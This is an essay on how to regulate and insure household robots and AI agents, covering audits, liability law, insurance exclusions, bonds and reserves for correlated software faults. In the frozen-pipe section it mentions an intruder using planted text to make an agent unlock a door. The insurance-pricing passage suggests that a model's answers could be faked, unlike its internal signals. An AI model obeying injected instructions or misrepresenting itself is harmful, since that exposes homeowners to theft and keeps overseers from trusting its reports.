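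England no longer lets developers choose who checks their work on its riskiest buildings. Judith Hackitt's 2018 review for the government, commissioned after the Grenfell Tower fire, criticized the conflict of interest this choice created. Since October 2023, a public regulator has handled the checks for tall residential buildings.

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors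 were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Wiring is harder to remeasure than smoke, but assigning inspectors at random and paying them from a central fund would work for wiring too.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators able to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, run tests and monitor compliance. The regulators would compete on cost and method. The government would audit their results and could take away a license.

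A private regulator for household agents could employ people who understand robot software, read logs as they arrive, and revise a rule in a week instead of waiting three years for the next edition of a code. One firm could also serve many counties, which would solve the problem in Miami-Dade, where the fleet is too small to pay for its own inspectors.

Robot makers would choose their own regulator, and a lenient one would be cheaper. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice poor results and withdraw the regulator's license. That works when poor results show up quickly, as with robots that drop plates. But a loose electrical connection may take ten years to cause a fire, and by then the regulator could have collected fees from half the industry. Assigning regulators at random, as in Gujarat, would remove the incentive to be lenient, but also most of the competition the plan depends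 on.

As a compromise, a maker could choose the private regulator that reviews its software and monitors its logs, and the state could choose which homes to sample and which electricians to send. The state would then have its own estimate of how often the wiring is faulty. If it found more faults than a regulator had reported, it would have grounds to act long before the fires.

### Checking the three jobs

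Requiring a permit for each visit by the hired cleaning robot would be impractical, because the visit would end before anyone read the application. Instead, the company should register, report how many homes it serves and disclose every injury. The most useful place to inspect is its control room, where an official could see how many homes each operator is watching and how long someone takes to respond when a robot gets stuck. The inspector would need the company's consent or a warrant, and the company would have to hide the homes shown on its screens.

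The ceiling light may need no permit today, whoever installs it. That exemption is reasonable for an electrician, but a fleet of robots doing 100,000 such jobs a year deserves more attention. Each robot could register its job automatically and photograph the joined wires before covering them. For the first few hundred jobs, an electrician would approve the connections by video before the robot closed the fixture. After that, electricians would take down the fixtures in 3,000 randomly chosen homes, and could repair any serious faults they found. Finding none would put the rate of serious faults below 1 in 1,000. At $200 a visit, the program would cost $600,000, or $6 for each light installed.

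The agent in the empty house might take 20 actions a day. Across 100,000 homes that is two million a day, so the agents would complete 30,000 actions in about 22 minutes. Almost none of those actions would count as evidence, because nobody would have checked whether the person who came through the door was the dog walker. A bigger fleet wouldn't fix the shortage of checked outcomes.

A setup test would be more useful. When an agent first takes control of a home, an installer or the owner could spend an hour creating problems for it to handle. They would unplug the router, warm the thermostat's sensor with a hand, tip water on the leak detector, and leave a phone at home while its owner walks around the block. They would repeat the test whenever the agent gained control of another lock or appliance. The results could stay in the house unless something went wrong. The city would need to know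 only that someone had done the test and which software version was running.

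## Liability, insurance and bonds: who pays for damage

An agent that has passed its setup test can still flood a house or injure somebody in it. When a contractor causes damage that inspections failed to prevent, compensation can come from lawsuits, several kinds of insurance, and a bond. Each covers different losses, and customers may learn only after a fire that the contractor was uninsured.

### A fire behind the kitchen counter

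Suppose a loose terminal starts a fire six years after the contractor rewired the kitchen in Oakland. The owner's home insurance normally pays first. It covers fire whether the cause was a contractor, an appliance or the owner's own bad wiring, but it doesn't pay to redo the defective connection. PropertyCasualty360 (2024) puts the average payout for fire and lightning claims at $83,991 for 2018 to 2022, using figures from the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body.

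After paying, the insurer can sue the contractor in the owner's place. The owner can also sue, for the deductible and any loss above the policy's limit. Usually only the customer can sue for breach of contract, on the grounds that the contractor promised to do the work properly. A later buyer or a neighbor can also sue for negligence if the contractor didn't take the care that a competent electrician would. A violation of the electrical code helps prove negligence, because California courts generally presume it when someone breaks a safety rule that exists to prevent that kind of accident. But the fire may have destroyed the terminal, and the state bars most lawsuits over property damage from hidden construction defects ten years after the job is finished.

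According to the insurance site Business Insurance USA, the contractor's general liability insurance, if any, pays such claims but not the cost of redoing the contractor's own work. Here it would pay for the burned cabinets but not for rewiring the bad outlet. Fires that start after the job fall under the policy's cover for completed work. Most of these policies cover damage that happens while the policy is in force, no matter when the contractor did the work. A contractor who retired and dropped the policy two years before the fire probably has no cover, despite having insurance on the day of the job.

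California doesn't require commercial general liability insurance for most contractor licenses, but contractors organized as limited liability companies need at least $1 million of cover, rising to $5 million for larger firms. Contractors who build a single-family house for its future occupant must state in writing whether they have this insurance, according to *Information About Commercial General Liability Insurance*, a notice from the Contractors State License Board.

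Workers' compensation covers a contractor's employees who get hurt at work, not damage to the house. It pays medical bills and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault, and in return the employee generally can't sue the employer. Some contractors without employees can claim an exemption. CSLB's *Senate Bill 291 Report* proposes allowing the exemption only for individual owners, and not in certain trades such as concrete and heating.

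### The $25,000 bond

Every licensed contractor in California must post a $25,000 bond or a cashier's check, according to CSLB's *A Guide to Contractor License Bonds* (2025). That is about 30% of the average fire payout and would leave $58,991 unpaid. If a fire destroys a 1,600-square-foot house that costs $400 a square foot to rebuild, the loss is $640,000 and the bond covers less than 4% of it. The $25,000 is also the limit for all claims combined. State law limits claimants other than homeowners to $7,500 of it, but several homeowners may have to share the rest.

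A contractor's license bond may not cover an accidental fire. The homeowner has to show damage from a violation of the license law, such as willfully ignoring the building code, and an honest mistake might not count. The bond is more useful against a contractor who takes a deposit and disappears.

A contractor's license bond does more to discourage misconduct than to compensate for it. The contractor has to repay the bonding company for every valid claim plus expenses, according to the bond seller Boss Bonds' *State of California Contractor License (NO Roofer or Pool License) Bond*. A payout can also lead the company to cancel the bond, and the board then suspends the license unless it receives a replacement within 30 days, according to CSLB's *Bond Basics*. To regain a revoked license, a contractor must post a further bond of $25,000 to $250,000 for at least two years.

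### Insurers as regulators

Fire insurers helped create much of the system that regulates the building trades because they wanted fewer fires in the buildings they insured. They paid for the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, and they helped write the first National Electrical Code in 1897.

An insurer can influence how owners look after their homes by charging more for a house with aluminum wiring, excluding a danger from the policy, or making cover conditional on a precaution such as a working smoke alarm. It can also inspect the house. In Florida, many insurers want an inspection of the roof, wiring, plumbing and heating before they cover an older house. They need no warrant, because the owner agrees to the visit in order to get the policy. Insurers could inspect home agents the same way and avoid the warrant problem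 that cities face, although an owner whose mortgage lender insists on insurance isn't entirely free to refuse.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for this kind of private regulation in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurers often reverse moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay. Insurers have claims data that governments lack, they lose money when they misjudge a risk, and competition pushes them to find cheap ways of preventing losses. For example, insurers pushed for airbags in cars, as Boddy and Joseph note in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025).

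Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers reduce risk much less, and less well, than supporters of regulation by insurance suppose. An insurer has little reason to prevent losses that its policies don't cover, and charging for a risk or excluding it is often cheaper than reducing it. Rivals can also copy whatever an insurer learns. If a $2 million study would show how to prevent $10 million of fires, an insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $1 million by paying for it, while its rivals would save the other $9 million.

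American car insurers got around the copying problem by jointly funding a crash-test institute. The problem may be smaller for household robots, because a few makers will probably account for most of the machines. An insurer that covers one maker's whole fleet keeps nearly all the savings from making it safer, at least until the maker changes insurers. A bigger obstacle is that household robots have produced almost no claims for insurers to learn from, while fire insurers have more than a century of them.

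### A hired robot injures a guest

Suppose a cleaning company's robot backs into a visiting grandmother while its operator is attending to another house, and she breaks her hip. Her simplest claim is against the company, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. The company may also have been negligent itself in giving one operator too many houses. She doesn't have to show that the robot was defective. The action log would be her best evidence if it records which house the operator was watching.

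She could also sue the robot's maker, because California has let bystanders bring product claims since 1969. A claim against the language model's developer would be harder, because she would have to show that the model caused the movement, not the motors, the operator or the firm's settings. The operator is also personally liable but is unlikely to have much money. The householder may share the blame, perhaps for letting a guest with a walking frame into the room where the robot was working. Tau makes that easier to argue by requiring an adult to be home.

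How the blame is divided matters most when somebody can't pay. Suppose an injured person has $120,000 in medical bills and other financial losses, plus $80,000 in damages for pain and suffering. A jury assigns 70% of the fault to the firm, 20% to the maker and 10% to the householder. In California, she can collect all the financial losses from any of the three, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If the maker is abroad and pays nothing, the firm owes up to $176,000 and the householder another $8,000, so she loses the maker's $16,000 share for pain and suffering. If the firm has also gone bankrupt, the householder could owe $128,000 despite being only 10% at fault.

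That is a strong reason to make operating firms carry insurance. Contractor law doesn't require it, because house cleaning needs no license and therefore no bond.

### An owned robot and a loose wire

If a household's own robot replaces the ceiling light and the connection burns three years later, contractor liability is a poor fit. Nobody agreed to do the job for the owner, who bought a machine and gave it an order. The company that made the robot decided how it would join and check the wires. Product liability puts the cost on that company, and in its strict form the victim doesn't have to prove the company was careless.

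California's leading case, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), also involved a machine in a private home. William Greenman was using a combination power tool in his workshop when a piece of wood flew out of it and hit him in the head. The state's supreme court held makers strictly liable for injuries from defects in products that they know people will use without inspecting them for defects, as robot owners generally will.

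Stewart's article for CLM sets out three kinds of product claim. If the robot left the light's screw loose because its wrist motor was weak, that would be a manufacturing defect. Software that never checked whether the screw was tight would be a design defect. If the robot couldn't recognize aluminum wiring and nobody told the owner, the claim would be failure to warn, which Stewart thinks may be the easiest to bring at first. California law also makes design claims easier for victims to prove. Since 1978, once the victim shows that a design caused the injury, the maker has had to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

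CLM's article argues that these rules are hard to apply to robots that keep learning after the sale, because it is unclear which "design" a victim would be challenging. The problem is real when a robot has learned a behavior from one household. It is less serious for ordinary updates, because the maker wrote them and can identify which version was running. An owner who replaces the maker's software with an openly available model has a much weaker claim against the maker.

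Rare mistakes are harder to classify. Suppose a robot leaves a dangerous connection in one light out of 10,000, and electricians do so in one out of 2,000. A jury might reasonably find that a robot five times as reliable as an electrician isn't defective, which would leave the victim with nothing. Requiring the maker to pay anyway wouldn't cost much. If the robots install 100,000 lights and each of the ten bad connections causes a fire of average cost, the total is about $840,000, or $8.40 a light. The drawback is that owners who do the job themselves pay no such charge, though they may be more dangerous than robots or electricians.

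The robot's maker may also stay liable for longer than an electrician would. California sets no general end date for product claims, so the maker could still face a lawsuit over a connection that burns after 12 years, whereas the ten-year limit would usually protect a contractor. The maker would surely argue that it deserves the same protection.

If the maker's employee was controlling the robot's hands, however, the company has performed a service, and the owner can sue it for the operator's negligence much as they could sue an electrician who came to the house. In California, a customer can also recover everything they paid an unlicensed company for work that requires a contractor's license.

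### A frozen pipe in an empty house

The software agent's most expensive ordinary mistake may involve heating. Suppose that in a house in the mountains near Lake Tahoe, the agent relies on a faulty sensor that reads 60 degrees in a room that is below freezing, and a pipe bursts. Many home policies exclude damage from frozen pipes unless the owner took reasonable care to keep the house heated. Whether leaving the heating to an AI agent counts as reasonable care is a new question. The owner would have a good case that it does if they had kept the thermostat's own minimum setting, but not if they had let the agent override it.

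If the insurer pays, it can try to recover the money from several companies. The sensor's maker is most clearly responsible, but proving that depends on someone having kept the sensor. The company that runs the agent might be negligent for trusting a single reading, but its terms of service may limit what it owes its customer. The model's developer will point out that the model responded sensibly to the temperature it received. The owner may have written the standing rule that turned the heating down.

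American courts have not settled whether software that runs on a company's servers counts as a product. If it doesn't, the homeowner has to prove negligence, which is difficult when the software's makers can't fully explain its decisions. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill (text on congress.wiki), would create a federal product-liability framework for AI systems. The claim may also be too small to pursue, since an expert on AI systems could cost more than $15,747, the average home insurance claim in PropertyCasualty360's figures.

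If an intruder uses planted text to make the agent unlock the door, the owner's theft insurance would probably pay. The owner would then have a reasonable case against an agent company that knew about such attacks and didn't require confirmation before unlocking.

### New rules in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product whether it comes inside a robot or separately, as Osborne Clarke explains. The company behind the agent in the empty house could therefore be strictly liable for a burst pipe. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed outside any business.

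The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely. Courts must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the company fails to hand over evidence that the court ordered it to disclose. If a robot maker refused a court order to produce the action log, for example, the court would presume that the robot was defective. The maker can still try to rebut any of these presumptions.

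A maker remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale if they come from its own updates or from its failure to supply a security update. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts will also consider a product's ability to keep learning. That largely answers Stewart's question about a design that changes. The importer of a foreign machine is liable alongside its maker, so a customer in Lyon wouldn't have to sue in Hangzhou.

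But the directive covers companies that make and supply products, not firms that use them. A guest in Milan who is knocked over by a hired cleaning robot would still have to rely on Italian negligence law to sue the cleaning firm. The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with such claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

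### Drafts in Congress

The most far-reaching current proposal in the United States is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its sponsors' November outline describes federal requirements for the most advanced models, known as frontier AI, and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

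How the bill would apply in homes depends largely on who counts as a third party. The grandmother with the broken hip surely would, as would a neighbor whose house caught fire, but the owner who told the robot to replace the light might not. A small model that runs inside the robot might also fall outside a law about frontier AI, even if it caused the accident. The bill hasn't yet been introduced, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

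A narrower draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released it in October (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Ingold's idea of making it easier to sue companies that ignore a safety framework would give companies another reason to get robots certified.

Maarten Herbosch, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, argues for only targeted changes to existing liability law, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. That seems right for household robots, because existing law already gives the grandmother and the owner of the ceiling light somebody to sue. The largest gaps concern software without a body and whether the company at fault can pay.

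### What insurers cover now

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for many American insurers, released optional generative AI exclusions for the general liability insurance that businesses buy. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from the technology. Another applies to policies that cover products and completed work. The forms define generative AI broadly enough that an insurer could apply the exclusions to a robot whose movements a language model had planned, or to a contractor who followed a chatbot's wiring advice. Each insurer decides whether to add the exclusions, and there seem to be no public figures on how many have. A cleaning firm could therefore truthfully tell a customer that it has liability insurance even though the policy excludes damage caused by its robots' decisions.

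Most home insurance policies don't mention robots. Stewart, in the CLM article, calls this "silent AI" because insurers and policyholders haven't settled whether the existing wording applies. A home policy might cover injuries the robot causes to a visitor, but probably not the owner's liability for recording that visitor. Cyber insurance may cover a leak of the recordings, but most cyber policies exclude physical injury.

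The liability part of a home insurance policy generally excludes injuries to members of the household, who are the people most exposed to a household robot. If NEO fell on the owner's daughter, the family would have to rely on health insurance and a claim against 1X. A paid care aide injured the same way would be better protected in California, which requires home insurers to include workers' compensation for many household employees. The aide could recover medical costs without proving fault.

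A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI, mostly to businesses. Since 2025, the Canadian startup Armilla has offered businesses a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI product performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, in San Francisco, has AI agents tested against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for companies that meet it, much as fire insurers once paid for product testing. Chinese insurers have begun to sell policies for humanoid robots that cover both damage to the machine and injuries to other people. CLM's article suggests that most companies using AI think their existing insurance is enough. No American policy for a household's robot or software agent seems to be widely available.

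### Bonds and prices for agents

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-level registry meant to make insurance for AI agents easier to sell. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes the agent a legal object with defined attributes and offers legal protections, including limited liability, as a reason to join. Full registration requires a surety bond administered by software and an agreed method for settling disputes. Courts could set aside the limited liability if somebody abused it. Werbach expects insurers to make registration worthwhile without a government mandate once they can identify agents and follow their records.

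*How to Count AIs* (2026) doubts that a voluntary registry would be enough. It proposes requiring any agent that takes economically significant actions to register through a new kind of legal entity, the A-corp, and requiring businesses to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that the A-corp would have identifiable assets that a victim could claim. Blycha and colleagues would also tie every agent to a legally responsible person. They warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

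These plans mainly address agents that trade online, where a victim may not know whose agent did the damage. A household robot is easier to trace because it is physically present. Registration would help more with a software agent operating in an empty house, where a lock may record only that it received a valid command, not which agent sent it.

Limited liability would be a mistake for either if it protected the companies behind them, because an injured person would be worse off with a bond than with a claim on those companies' assets. A contractor's bond would also be too small for a large fleet. A contractor with a $25,000 bond who does 200 jobs a year has $125 of bond for each job. A fleet that installed 100,000 lights a year would need a $12.5 million bond to match that, and a $25,000 bond would provide only 25 cents a light.

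Insurers would also need a way to decide what to charge. Boddy and Joseph, of Harvard, suggest basing premiums partly on how much agency a model has, which they treat as separate from its intelligence. They would measure how rigidly it holds its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They would take these measurements from signals inside the model, which are harder to fake than its answers. Regulators would set minimum insurance coverage, and high-agency systems in sensitive settings would cost more to insure unless they had extra safeguards.

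It makes sense to price persistence in a home, because a robot that gives up on a jammed cupboard after two attempts is less likely to pull it off the wall than one that keeps trying. But Boddy and Joseph's proposal still needs testing, and agency is only part of the risk. GPT-6 Astra's mistakes with the stove required no persistence, and a robot that a person controls throughout has very little agency but can still fall on a child. As with certification, it would be better to base the price on what the agent may do, then adjust it for how independently the agent acts.

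### Reserves for a fault in every home

Failures that hit many homes at once change how much money an insurer must keep available, even when the average loss stays the same. The earlier example compared independent mistakes with shared software faults across 100,000 homes, where both caused 100 failures on average. Suppose each failure costs $84,000, about the average fire claim, and the software gets one risky update a year. A useful standard for comparison is the European rule that insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

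| How failures occur | Average loss a year | Loss in a 1-in-200 year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | $8.4 million | $10.6 million |
| One update in ten causes failures in 1% of homes | $8.4 million | $88.4 million |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance of failure in every home | $8.4 million | $0 |

The insurer needs enough money to cover about 126 failures with independent mistakes and about 1,052, more than eight times as many, with the faulty updates. If investors expect a return of 8% a year on money held in reserve, holding capital above the average loss costs less than $2 a home for independent mistakes and about $64 for the updates. That is on top of the $84 a home that covers the average loss.

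The standard fails in the last row. It requires enough capital to cover the worst year in 200, so it would require none for a fault with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, even though that fault would cost $8.4 billion.

Releasing updates in stages would greatly reduce the damage from faulty ones. If a bad update reaches only a first group of 1,000 homes, it should cause about ten failures and cost about $840,000, compared with $84 million if it goes to every home at once. An insurer has good reason to make staged release a condition of cover, as Ben-Shahar and Logue would predict. But Abraham and Schwarcz's objection applies if the policy has a limit. An insurer that will pay at most $50 million has no financial reason to prevent the other $34 million in damage.

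Losses above the limit fall on the maker or, if the maker goes bankrupt, on home insurers and owners. A home insurer may not know that 20,000 of its customers have the same robot, because it has never asked. Abraham and Schwarcz warned in 2021 that cyber insurers faced a similar danger, since one attack on widely used software could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Home insurers could ask which agents control the stove, the heating and the locks, and limit how many homes they insure with any one agent.

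Insurers could also pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Reinsurers pay for hurricanes that cost far more than $8.4 billion, but they have long records of storms, and a hurricane that hits Florida won't also hit California. Nobody has such records for robot software. Ten years without a fault that affects every home at once would rule out only a yearly chance above about 26%. If the true chance were 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 1,000, the average loss would be $1,680 a home each year, not $84. Insurers that can't tell which chance is right will probably cap or exclude the loss, and owners could have to pay much of it unless a government agrees to pay above the cap.
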